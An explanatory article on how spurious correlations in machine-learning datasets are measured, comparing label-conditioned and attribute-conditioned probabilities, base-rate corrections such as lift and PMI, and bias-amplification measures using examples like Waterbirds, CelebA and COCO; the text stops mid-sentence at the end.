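# Measuring spurious correlation in machine-learning datasets: conditional probability, conditional entropy and their flaws

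## What is a spurious correlation in a dataset, and what is there to measure?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the label a model should learn to predict and some property other than what the label means. The usual example is a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) for photos of cows and camels. Cows are mostly photographed on pasture and camels in the desert, so a classifier can do well on ordinary photos by looking at the ground, but it then tends to mistake a cow on yellow sand for a camel. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a medical example. A model for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient before the X-ray. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals,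 which helped the model predict how common the disease was.

Researchers have proposed several measures of the strength of such a link, and these measures give conflicting results. All of them are calculated from the same small table of counts.

### The joint table

The label is the target, written Y, and each of its possible outcomes y is a class. The property that goes along with the target is the spurious attribute, S. Each setting s of the attribute is a value, so "water" and "land" are two values of the attribute "background". (Some papers call a value a "feature".)

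Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, imagine a dataset in which boats are the only objects that ever appear on water. A milder version of their example, with 1,000 photos, has some boats on trailers and in boatyards, and some stretches of water without a boat:

| | Boat | No boat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Land | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

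This is a joint table, with one cell for each pairing of a value with a class. Dividing a cell's count by 1,000 gives a joint probability, such as P(water, boat) = 0.04. Dividing the totals in the margins by 1,000 gives the base rates, which are the frequencies of each class and each value in the whole dataset. Here P(boat) = 0.10 and P(water) = 0.05.

The conditional probability P(A|B), read "the probability of A given B", is the share of cases where B holds in which A also holds. It equals P(A, B) divided by P(B). Each cell of the table gives two conditional probabilities. P(s|y) is the share of class y that has value s, and P(y|s) is the share of the cases with value s that belong to class y. They have the same numerator but different denominators, so they usually differ.

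The target and the attribute are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Formally, P(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) in every cell, or equivalently, P(y|s) = P(y) wherever s occurs. With the base rates above, 0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 5 photos would show boats on water if the two were independent. The table has 40, so background and boat are dependent.

### Entropy and divergence

Independence either holds or it doesn't, and it holds exactly in hardly any real dataset. Some of the measures use two quantities from information theory to express how strong the dependence is.

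Entropy expresses how uncertain an outcome is. For a variable X whose outcomes x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because someone who always bets on heads will seldom be wrong. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

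The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)).

The KL divergence is zero if P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose that a coin is fair (P) and a gambler believes that it lands heads nine times in ten (Q). The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten and the gambler believes that it is fair, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. The order of the two distributions therefore matters and has to be clear in any formula that uses KL divergence. The divergence is infinite if Q gives probability zero to an outcome that is possible under P. Papers that use natural logarithms report smaller figures for the same distributions because they measure in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

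### What the table cannot show

We can't tell from the counts alone that the link between water and boats is spurious. If we replaced "water" with "sail" and "land" with "no sail" and kept every number the same, few people would object to a classifier that used the sail, because a sail is part of the boat. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on someone's judgement about which features a classifier should use.

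That judgement may be about cause. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, takes its definition from statistics, where a correlation is spurious when it is a coincidence or when an outside variable produces it. The judgement may instead be about the data the model will be used on later. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines a spurious correlation as one where the label and the attribute are dependent in the training data but independent in the test data. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) joins the two ideas, describing concepts that correlate in training but not in testing because neither causes the other.

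The two tests can give opposite results. Bell and Wang point out that tidal range and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation between them is spurious by the causal test. But the correlation is also stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might work reasonably well indefinitely.

Few researchers apply the causal test. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlation and found that 44% used whether a correlation generalises to new data as the criterion, 36% used whether it is relevant to the task, and 4% used whether it is causal. They conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself. They also complain that researchers who use the most popular criterion, generalisation, seldom specify which new data they mean. Any correlation fails in some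 imaginable dataset, so "generalises" means little unless the conditions are specified.

A purely statistical definition has the same problem. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a method for finding spurious correlations in text, counts a class y and an attribute value s as a spurious pair whenever P(y|s) differs from P(y), so the sail would qualify. The method adds judgement by prompting a language model to propose only patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the task, and it can also discard patterns that cover so much of a class that they look like part of its definition. The measures themselves only quantify how strong the dependence is once somebody has decided that it is unwanted.

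### Aligned and conflicting samples

Suppose that a model ignores the boats altogether and answers "boat" whenever it detects water. Nam and colleagues call a sample bias-aligned if an unintended rule of this kind classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if the rule gets it wrong. Among the 1,000 photos, the 40 boats on water and the 890 boatless photos on land are aligned. The 10 empty stretches of water and the 60 boats on land conflict. (Kuang and colleagues later added bias-neutral samples, which carry no biased value at all.)

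So the rule is right on 93% of the photos, but a model that always answered "no boat" would be right on 90%. If background and boat were independent and their totals stayed the same, 860 of the photos would still fall in the two aligned cells. The share of aligned samples is easy to count, but a high share does not by itself mean a strong correlation.

### Datasets with a correlation built in

Much of the research on spurious correlation uses deliberately biased datasets. The designer picks a target and a spurious attribute, pairs each attribute value with a different class, and draws nearly all the data from these pairs. In a table with attribute values as rows and their paired classes as columns in the same order, nearly all the examples then fall on the diagonal, a pattern Kuang and colleagues call a "diagonal distribution".

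Nam and colleagues give the recipe as a formula. If g(y) is the value that the designer has matched with class y, and the attribute has k values, then

P(s|y) = p_align if s = g(y), and p_conflict / (k − 1) for every other s,

where p_align and p_conflict are the shares of aligned and conflicting samples. Their Colored MNIST starts from 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits. They draw ten colours at random, match one with each digit, and give 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5% of the images the matching colour, with a little random variation in the shade. The remaining images take one of the other nine colours. At the 99.5% setting only about 300 images in the whole training set go against the rule. Corrupted CIFAR-10 does the same with 50,000 small photos of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of damage to the picture, such as snow, fog or pixelation.

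*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the best-known example with two classes. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on oceans or lakes and 95% of landbirds appear in bamboo or broadleaf forest, while the rest appear in the wrong habitat. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the training counts as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so class and background are uncorrelated.

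Designers can also discard examples until only the diagonal cells contain data. One experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) starts from restaurant reviews and keeps only the positive ones that mention ambiance and the negative ones that do not. That leaves 4,038 training examples and two empty cells. *AIM* (2025) uses both the 95% version of Waterbirds and a 100% version, in which every bird appears on its matching background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also reports results on Waterbirds with and without the mismatched birds.

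### Found data

Datasets that nobody biased on purpose tend to differ from the benchmarks. Kuang and colleagues give the example of COCO, a large collection of captioned photos from the internet, with the presence of a skateboard as the target and gender as the attribute. Men appear with skateboards much more often than women do, as *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* (2023) also found. But most photos of men have no skateboard, and no object is associated with women the way skateboards are with men.

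The attribute is hard to determine in such data. COCO has no gender labels, so researchers infer them from words in the captions. In *Balancing the Picture* (2023), this method labelled 30,541 of the 118,287 training images male and 11,781 female, and left the other 75,965 undefined. Human checkers in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) confirmed 95% of the male labels and 92% of the female ones in a sample. Many of the disagreements involved people too indistinct or hidden to judge, where caption writers had tended to rely on context or stereotype. If a writer assumes that a distant skateboarder is a man, that slightly inflates the correlation between men and skateboards that the table is meant to record.

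The other main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The news organisation ProPublica, where they worked, reported that COMPAS classed 59% of Black defendants as more likely to reoffend, while 51% did reoffend. Kuang and colleagues take race as the attribute and risk level as the target, and find a dependence much weaker than the near-total pairing of a benchmark. The target is also unusual as ground truth because it is itself the output of an algorithm.

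Found data can be diagonal as well. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, and Kuang and colleagues get a clear diagonal from it with heavy makeup as the target and gender as the attribute. The pattern breaks when the target is blond hair. According to *Mind the GAP*, the training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, against 71,629 women and 66,874 men with other hair. Blond men are rare, as the correlation requires, but most of the women are not blond either. The shape therefore depends on which pair of attributes a researcher picks. The 1,000 photos resemble the blond-hair case in one respect, since most of the boats are on land.

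### What a measure is for

Benchmark designers use a measure to set the strength of a spurious correlation. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) built three versions of the photo dataset NICO++, with correlations of 75%, 90% and 95% between six classes and six contexts such as grass or water. The Spurious-Motif benchmark consists of artificial graphs in which the shape of the base is spuriously correlated with the class, and *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) trains on it with a bias parameter of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Almost any number will do for this purpose, provided that it rises with the correlation and everyone sets it the same way.

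A measure used to audit a found dataset must also allow common attributes to be compared with rare ones. Ravuru and Srivastava audited MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They turned each candidate pattern into a test that a computer can run on every example, made a two-by-two table for each pairing of a pattern with a label, and kept the pairings that passed a significance test on one part of the data and again on another. The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with contradiction, meaning that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word is present as when it is absent.

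The most ambitious use is to predict harm to a model. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image classifier that reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background, a figure called the worst-group accuracy. Someone who has a dataset but no trained model yet would like to estimate the risk of such a gap from the joint table, but the table describes only the data. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the odds ratio for "never" does not by itself show whether a language model trained on those sentences relies on the word.

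## Should one condition on the label or on the spurious attribute?

Researchers have used both conditional probabilities from the joint table to express the strength of a spurious correlation. One is the target-conditioned probability, P(s|y), and the other is the spurious-conditioned probability, P(y|s). For the photos,

P(water|boat) = 40 / 100 = 0.40, and

P(boat|water) = 40 / 50 = 0.80.

So the link between water and boats looks moderate in one direction and strong in the other. Most of the boats are on land, but most of the stretches of water have a boat on them. Bayes' rule connects the two numbers:

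P(y|s) = P(s|y) × P(y) / P(s).

Boats are twice as common in the dataset as water (0.10 against 0.05), so the probability of a boat given water is twice the probability of water given a boat. The two probabilities are equal only if the class and the attribute value are equally common.

### Why the benchmarks hid the choice

In a typical benchmark, class and value are equally common by construction. Take the recipe that Nam and colleagues use for Colored MNIST, and suppose that the k classes are the same size. Each colour then collects a share p_align of its own class and a share p_conflict / (k − 1) of each of the others. Its base rate is

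P(s) = (1/k) × [p_align + (k − 1) × p_conflict / (k − 1)] = 1/k,

because p_align and p_conflict add up to 1. That is also the base rate of every class, so the two conditional probabilities both equal p_align. A designer who announces "95% correlation" doesn't need to add which way round it goes.

Unequal class sizes make little difference here if the correlation is strong enough. Kuang and colleagues prove, for two classes and two values, that if both values predict their classes almost perfectly, the base rate of each value must be close to that of its class. For example, if nearly all the water photos show boats and nearly all the land photos show none, then hardly any of the boats are on land, so the water photos and the boat photos are almost the same set.

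"Almost" leaves some room, though. The published counts for Waterbirds and for the hair-colour task in CelebA are enough to work out both probabilities:

| Pairing | Target-conditioned | Spurious-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal classes, 95% aligned | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Waterbirds: water and waterbird | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Waterbirds: land and landbird | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| CelebA: man and not blond | 0.48 | 0.98 |
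| CelebA: woman and blond | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Photos: water and boat | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The Waterbirds dataset has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so the 5% of landbirds that appear on water make up 15% of the water photos. A model that answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water is therefore right on 85% of those photos instead of 95%.

On CelebA the direction even decides which correlation a researcher finds. Someone who conditions on gender finds that 98% of men are not blond and that only 24% of women are blond, so the correlation seems to be about men. Someone who conditions on hair finds that 94% of blond people are women, while people without blond hair are split about evenly, so it seems to be about blond women. (Part of that 98% merely reflects how few people in the dataset are blond at all.)

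Averaging can again hide the difference between P(y|s) and P(s|y). In Waterbirds, the average of each over all the images is the share of aligned images, 4,555 out of 4,795, or 95%. A single percentage for a whole dataset may therefore be the same whichever variable one conditions on.

### Who uses which

Kuang and colleagues call the earlier definitions of spurious correlation "rather vague or flawed". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) similarly finds that the field still has no unified formal definition of "shortcut", a near-synonym for a spurious attribute that a model exploits.

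Kuang and colleagues list two earlier papers that measure P(s|y). *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, by Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, compares fairness methods on synthetic and real data. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, by Wang and Russakovsky (2023), studies whether a model inherits bias from its earlier training. Wang and Russakovsky use gender as the attribute and CelebA labels such as earrings or bags under the eyes as the targets. They divide the number of women with earrings by the number of people with earrings and call the result the "correlation level". This is P(woman|earrings), so Kuang and colleagues classify their paper correctly.

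The list for P(y|s) has four papers and is less consistent. Yenamandra and colleagues belong on it because their formula requires a minimum share of the samples with a spurious value, typically 70% or more, to have the same label. The 98% they report for CelebA fits this formula, since it is the share of men who are not blond. But they describe correlation strength in their test settings as the degree of group imbalance within classes, which conditions on the label instead.

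*Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* also belongs on the list, though its formula looks as if it should not. For each of 80 kinds of object in COCO, it divides the number of photos that show the object with a man by the number that show it with a man or a woman. This is the same fraction as the correlation level for earrings, with men in place of women. What differs is the target. A captioning system has to choose between the words "man" and "woman", and the risk is that it will take its cue from the motorcycle. Gender is therefore the target and the motorcycle is the spurious value, which makes the fraction P(y|s). (It averages 0.65 over the objects in the training data.)

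The other two papers don't clearly choose between the label and the attribute. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) set the strength of the correlation by the share of bias-conflicting samples in the training set, from 0.5% to 5%. This is one minus the share of aligned samples, so it also conditions on neither variable. They introduce the problem with a dataset in which most of the birds are in front of a blue sky, which conditions on the label, P(sky|bird). They then build a set of portraits with age as the target, in which most of the women are young, which conditions on the attribute, P(young|woman).

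*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) generates artificial data with two classes, +1 and −1, and attributes that can be positive or negative. The paper defines an attribute's predictivity as the probability that its sign matches the class. This is another aligned share, and the two conditional probabilities equal it because the classes are the same size and the distributions are symmetrical.

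Kuang and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem, noting that some of these papers assume a single correlation strength for the whole attribute when constructing a benchmark. It would be fairer to say that those papers didn't need to choose between conditioning on the label and conditioning on the attribute than to say that they favoured one.

### The case for conditioning on the spurious attribute

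A classifier receives a photo and has to produce a label. If it has detected only water, its best guess is "boat", which will be right 80% of the time. The other number, 40%, would help someone who knew the photo showed a boat and had to guess the background, but a boat classifier doesn't know the label in advance.

Kuang and colleagues also argue for conditioning on the spurious attribute, based on how models learn. Researchers generally expect the spurious attribute to be easier to learn than the target. The model can then use the attribute while it is still learning its decision rule, so the measure should take the attribute as given and treat the target as unknown.

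The best evidence for the premise comes from Hermann and colleagues, who varied an attribute's predictivity separately from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In their simplest experiments, they raised availability by scaling up the part of the input that carries the attribute. The intended attribute matched the class in 90% of cases. When the spurious attribute matched it in only 85% but was 64 times as strong in the input, neural networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours gave the two attributes, an image classifier also favoured the larger shape, even when that shape was the less reliable guide.

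The next experiment used Waterbirds images whose labels matched the type of bird 99% of the time. As the link between label and background grew stronger, accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have.

These results explain why a model might rely on the background more than the joint table warrants. They do less to settle which variable to condition on, because the two conditional probabilities are equal in the artificial data and the experiments can't favour either. The argument for conditioning on the attribute also doesn't require the attribute to be easy to learn. A model that learned to detect water only late in training, after it had learned about hulls and masts, would still be using the water to predict the label. P(boat|water) would still be the relevant probability, because the attribute is part of the input and the label is the output.

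A second argument looks at the training objective. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, start from maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a classifier, which minimises the average of −log p(label|input) over the training data. They split each input into a part u that defines the class, such as the shape of a digit, and a part b that does not, such as its colour. The average loss then becomes

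E over p(b) × p(u|b) of [loss],

where E is the expected value. The common pairings of shape and colour dominate the average because p(u|b) is high for them, and this is how the correlation gets into the model. Their remedy is to multiply each sample's loss by 1/p(u|b), which cancels the term.

The same average can equally well be written with p(u) × p(b|u), however, and Do and colleagues do write it that way too. They mention 1/p(b|u) as an alternative weight. The photos show what each would do if the label stands in for u and the background for b:

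| Photos | Number | Total weight with 1/P(label given background) | Total weight with 1/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| No boat on water | 10 | 50 | 900 |
| Boat on land | 60 | 950 | 100 |
| No boat on land | 890 | 950 | 900 |

Both sets of weights remove the correlation by making boat and background independent. The first gives the two classes equal weight and leaves water at 5% of the total weight. The second gives the two backgrounds equal weight and leaves boats at 10%. One might prefer the first because it also corrects the shortage of boats.

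Do and colleagues define dataset bias as p(u|b) differing from p(u), or p(b|u) differing from p(b). These conditions are equivalent because, by Bayes' rule, p(u|b)/p(u) = p(b|u)/p(b). In the photo example, 0.80 is eight times the base rate of boats, and 0.40 is also eight times the base rate of water.

They prefer p(u|b), the probability of the label given the spurious attribute, largely for practical reasons. Usually nobody has labelled the attribute, so the probabilities have to be estimated. They train a second classifier with a loss function that makes it rely even more on whatever is easy to learn, and use its output as a rough estimate of p(u|b). Estimating p(b|u) would be much harder because it would require a model that generates the unlabelled attribute.

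They also offer a causal reason. To estimate a treatment's effect from observational data, statisticians often weight each person by the inverse of the probability that someone like them would get the treatment. If the background is the confounder, the class-defining part of the image is the treatment and the label is the outcome, then that probability is p(u|b). This supports conditioning on the background only if one accepts those roles.

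When 0.5% of the samples were conflicting and the attribute's values were known, the weights raised accuracy from 80.2% to 96.2% on Colored MNIST and from 28.0% to 36.5% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. An existing method, BiasBal, did better on both, with 97.4% and 45.5%. The comparison did not include the opposite weights, so it is evidence that reweighting helps but doesn't show which variable to condition on.

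### The case for conditioning on the label

The main attraction of P(s|y) is that it does not change when the class proportions do. Suppose someone includes each of the 100 boat photos nine times in the training set, so that boats make up half of it. The set now has 360 photos of boats on water and 540 of boats on land, plus the same 10 boatless photos of water and 890 of land. P(water|boat) is still 0.40 (360/900), but P(boat|water) has risen from 0.80 to 0.97 (360/370). Land has also become a weaker sign that there is no boat, since the share of land photos without one has fallen from 94% to 62%.

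The dataset contains no new photos, and boats appear on water as often as before. If the measure is meant to describe how boats and water occur together in the world the photos came from, the jump from 0.80 to 0.97 is an artefact.

Researchers routinely balance the classes in a dataset. Yenamandra and colleagues sample the classes equally during training because their model might otherwise predict only the largest class, and Hermann and colleagues generate their artificial datasets with balanced classes. Two people who audited the same collection, one before balancing and one after, would get the same P(s|y) but different values of P(y|s).

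One reply is that the jump reflects a real change for the model. A model trained on the copied photos can follow the rule "water means boat" and be right 97% of the time, so the rule is more useful to it than before. A measure of how much the training set encourages this shortcut has to change with the training set. P(water|boat) doesn't capture the change because it stays at 0.40 however many copies the training set contains.

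The other reply is that P(y|s) has the same kind of stability with respect to the attribute. If someone makes 19 copies of each water photo, so that half the dataset shows water, P(boat|water) stays at 0.80 and P(water|boat) rises from 0.40 to 0.93. Which number is an artefact therefore depends on how people collected the data. Somebody who searched the internet for 100 boats and 900 other scenes chose the number of boats, and should be wary of P(boat|water). The chest X-rays came hospital by hospital. The share of a hospital's patients who have pneumonia is a fact about that hospital, but the share of all pneumonia cases that come from it depends partly on how many X-rays it contributed. In that case P(y|s) is the number to trust. (The odds ratio, which Ravuru and Srivastava used for their text patterns, is about 59 for the photos and survives both kinds of copying.)

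Copying the 10 photos of empty water also adds no variety, which neither probability measures. An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that variety matters a good deal; in it, a varied supply of counterexamples helped more than a high proportion of them. They trained networks on Colored MNIST and separately controlled the share of bias-conflicting samples in each training batch and the size of the pool those samples came from. Accuracy on unbiased test images was 67.2% when half of each batch was bias-conflicting but the pool was only 1% of the dataset. It was 78.0% when only 1% of each batch was bias-conflicting but the pool was 5% of the dataset.

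### Which purpose each direction serves

P(s|y) is the natural quantity to set when building a benchmark. Colored MNIST starts with labelled images and assigns each a colour, and Waterbirds starts with cut-out birds and places each on a background, so in both the class is fixed before the value of the spurious attribute is chosen.

P(s|y) is also the right number for questions about how a dataset represents a class. If 94% of the blond people in a dataset are women, it has few examples for teaching a model to recognise blond men. The fact that 98% of the men are not blond shows this less directly.

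P(y|s) is the better measure of the risk that a model will use the attribute as a shortcut, since it is the shortcut's success rate. Wang and Russakovsky explain the correlation level as how useful it is for the model to keep relying on gender, which corresponds to P(y|s), but they compute P(s|y).

Their measure did work, all the same. They took a model that had first learned to classify gender, trained it further on 11 CelebA attributes, and compared the result with models whose first task was something else. They did this at each attribute's natural correlation level and again with the level set to 80%. The higher the level, the more bias the model took over from its earlier training. (The coefficient in their regression was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 3.85, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.)

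For a single target with fixed base rates, Bayes' rule makes P(y|s) a constant multiple of P(s|y), so the two rise and fall together. They can rank correlations differently only when the base rates differ, for example when someone compares a common target with a rare one. An experimenter who varies one correlation can therefore use either measure, but someone auditing an existing dataset to decide which of dozens of attributes to worry about first has to choose between them.

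### Keeping the two directions apart

So far we have considered models that predict only one of two correlated variables, but some models predict both. A captioning model that writes "a man at a keyboard" predicts both the person's gender and the object, and it could have inferred either one from the other. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) argue that both directions matter in such cases and that a single measure should not mix them.

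Their subject is bias amplification, the tendency of a model to exaggerate the correlations in its training data. They call the two halves the attribute (here, gender) and the task (here, whether a given object is in the picture), and they define two differences:

attribute to task: P(predicted task | attribute) − P(task | attribute)

task to attribute: P(predicted attribute | task) − P(attribute | task)

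Each difference subtracts one of the two conditional probabilities from the joint table from the same probability recomputed with the model's prediction in place of the truth for one of the two variables. The measure reverses the sign for negatively correlated pairs, so that a positive result always means the model has exaggerated the pattern, and then averages over all pairs of attribute and task.

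In 2017, Zhao and colleagues proposed an earlier measure, which compared P(predicted man | predicted keyboard) with P(man | keyboard). In COCO, 70% of the people pictured with keyboards were men, but when the model predicted a keyboard, it also predicted a man 83% of the time. Zhao and colleagues counted this rise as amplified bias, and in a sense it was. But because the measure used predictions for both the person and the object, the rise could have come from the model wrongly predicting keyboards in images of men or wrongly predicting men in images of keyboards.

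Wang and Russakovsky compared the two directions of conditioning using the same model's predictions. The model under-predicted keyboards in images of men (0.20%, against a true figure of 0.32%) but over-predicted men in images that contained a keyboard (78%, against a true figure of 70%). The fault seems to lie with the gender prediction, so an engineer who tried to fix the object detector would have been working on the wrong part.

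A simple adjustment supports this diagnosis. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images, while the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold so that the shares matched, the overall amplification on the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction that Zhao and colleagues had designed to reduce amplification lowered it only to 0.021.

They also tested whether the two scores change for the right reasons. They trained a model to predict gender and 66 kinds of object in COCO, first on the original images and then with the people masked out. Masking leaves gender little influence on which objects the model predicts, but it makes the objects the main clue to gender. As expected, the attribute-to-task score fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051, and the task-to-attribute score rose from 0.027 to 0.049. The older measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which on its own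 would suggest that hiding people's gender makes a model more biased overall.

The two directions also call for different remedies. Wang and Russakovsky think there are very few good reasons to predict someone's gender. If a captioning system always wrote "person", the task-to-attribute problem would disappear, but the attribute-to-task problem would remain, because a woman in the image could still lead the system to report an object that isn't there.

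Reducing bias in one direction can increase it in the other. Equalizer, for example, is a captioning model trained to get gendered words right. For one image, the ordinary model described a man selling bananas at a market. Equalizer corrected the man to a woman, but it also added a red dress and an umbrella that were not in the picture.

The sizes of scores in the two directions are hard to compare because the scores are differences between probabilities, so anything rare gets a small one. The keyboard predictions for men fell by more than a third, from 0.32% to 0.20%, a difference of only 0.0012, while the gender predictions rose by about a ninth, from 70% to 78%, a difference of 0.08. Low starting probabilities probably also explain much of the gap in a test on FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks in sentences. Measured against an even split between "he" and "she", FitBERT scored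 0.137 when it chose a pronoun to go with an occupation and 0.008 when it chose an occupation to go with a pronoun. Many occupations could fill the blank, so each has a low probability to start with.

The split also needs a trained model. Before a model makes predictions, the data contain only one dependence between keyboards and men, and P(man|keyboard) and P(keyboard|man) divide the same cell of the table by different totals. Once a single target is chosen, only the attribute-to-task direction can go wrong, and its baseline is P(y|s).

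## How should a measure allow for base rates?

P(y|s) is the success rate of a shortcut, but a shortcut can succeed often merely because the class it predicts is common. For the photos, P(boat|water) is 0.80, while

P(no boat|land) = 890 / 950 = 0.937.

Of all the photos, 90% have no boat, so learning that a photo shows land raises the probability of "no boat" only from 0.90 to 0.937. Learning that it shows water raises the probability of "boat" from 0.10 to 0.80. Judged by conditional probability alone, land is still the better sign, because 0.937 is higher than 0.80 and the comparison ignores the base rates.

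Kuang and colleagues point out that both conditional probabilities can be high even when the target and the attribute are independent. If the backgrounds were independent of boats and the totals stayed the same, 855 of the 1,000 photos would show land without a boat. P(no boat|land) would be 0.90 and P(land|no boat) would be 0.95, so reversing the direction of conditioning would not reveal the independence.

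Benchmarks with equally sized classes don't have this problem. Every digit in Colored MNIST has a base rate of 0.10, so an alignment of 0.95 is 0.85 above the base rate for every colour.

### Ovens in COCO

The flaw has led to at least one wrong conclusion about a real dataset. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gave each object or activity a bias score, the share of the people pictured with it who belong to a given group. The paper counted the object or activity as linked to the group if the score was above 1/|G|, where |G| is the number of groups, so the threshold for two genders is one half.

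That threshold would be sensible if the dataset had as many women as men, but COCO has about 2.5 times as many men. Wang and Russakovsky's *Directional Bias Amplification* gives ovens as an example. Men are 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the score links ovens to men, even though men are 71% of the people in the dataset. If gender and ovens were independent, 1.29% of the images would show a man and an oven. Only 1.03% do, so ovens are correlated with women.

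The same mistake affects the evaluation of a trained model. When the model of Zhao and colleagues predicted an oven, it also predicted a man 10 percentage points less often than expected from the training data. Their measure counted this as a reduction in bias, although the model had exaggerated the link between ovens and women.

Wang and Russakovsky also construct an example in which the sign comes out reversed:

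| | Not doing the task | Doing the task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Group B | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 50 | 120 |

Suppose a third of group A and two thirds of group B do a task, so the task is associated with B. But A is three times as large as B and supplies 30 of the 50 people who do the task, or 60%, so by this score the task is associated with A. Suppose a model then exaggerates the true pattern as much as possible by predicting the task for everyone in B and nobody in A. A's share of the predicted cases falls from 60% to zero, so the measure gives −0.6. Wang and Russakovsky's measure gives +0.33 for the same predictions.

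The corrected rule for the sign checks whether P(group, task) is larger than P(group) × P(task), which is the test of independence from the joint table. The old and new rules disagree whenever the group's share of the task lies between 1/|G| and the group's base rate. For men in COCO, they disagree on any object for which men's share is between 50% and 71%.

The old rule can also miss a small group. In another of their examples, three groups have 50, 50 and 30 members, of whom 40, 10 and 20 do the task. Members of the smallest group do it more often than average (67% against 54%), but they make up only 29% of the people who do it, which is below the threshold of one third.

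These cases cast some doubt on the headline figures too. Zhao and colleagues found that 64.6% of the verbs in imSitu, a dataset of photographed activities, favoured men. They also used a threshold of one half there, so the figure may partly reflect how many men are in the photos. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) distinguishes the two biases being mixed up. Representational bias is an unequal number of people from each group, and stereotypical bias is an association between a group and a class.

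### Six ways to correct for the base rate

Wang and Russakovsky use base rates to decide which way a correlation runs. To compare the strength of two correlations, one also has to build the base rate into the size of the measure. The simplest way is to subtract it:

excess = P(y|s) − P(y) = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

Kuang and colleagues use the excess in their proofs as a simpler stand-in for the measure they recommend, which is based on KL divergence. The largest possible excess is 1 − P(y), so an attribute value that settled the matter completely would get 0.90 for "boat" but only 0.10 for "no boat". They therefore also divide the excess by its maximum:

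share of the maximum = (P(y|s) − P(y)) / (1 − P(y)) = 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.778.

In other words, water closes 78% of the distance between the base rate and certainty.

One can also divide by the base rate instead of subtracting it. The result is the lift:

lift = P(y|s) / P(y) = 0.80 / 0.10 = 8.

By Bayes' rule, the lift is the same in both directions, so there is no need to choose which variable to condition on. The logarithm of the lift is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Here it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The PMI is zero under independence and negative for pairs that occur together less often than chance would predict. ("Pointwise" means that it applies to a single cell of the table; mutual information is the average over all the cells.)

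Lift can't exceed 1/P(y), which is 10 for "boat" and 1.11 for "no boat", so a common class can never get a high one. Normalised PMI puts every pair on a scale from −1 to 1:

normalised PMI = PMI / −log₂ P(s, y) = 3 / 4.64 = 0.65.

It reaches 1 only if the value and the class never occur without each other. Even if all 50 water photos had a boat, the score for water and boat would be only 0.77, because half of the boats would still be on land.

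Ducher's Z, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues borrow from biology, compares the surplus in a cell with the largest surplus that the totals allow. For a pair that occurs together more often than chance would predict,

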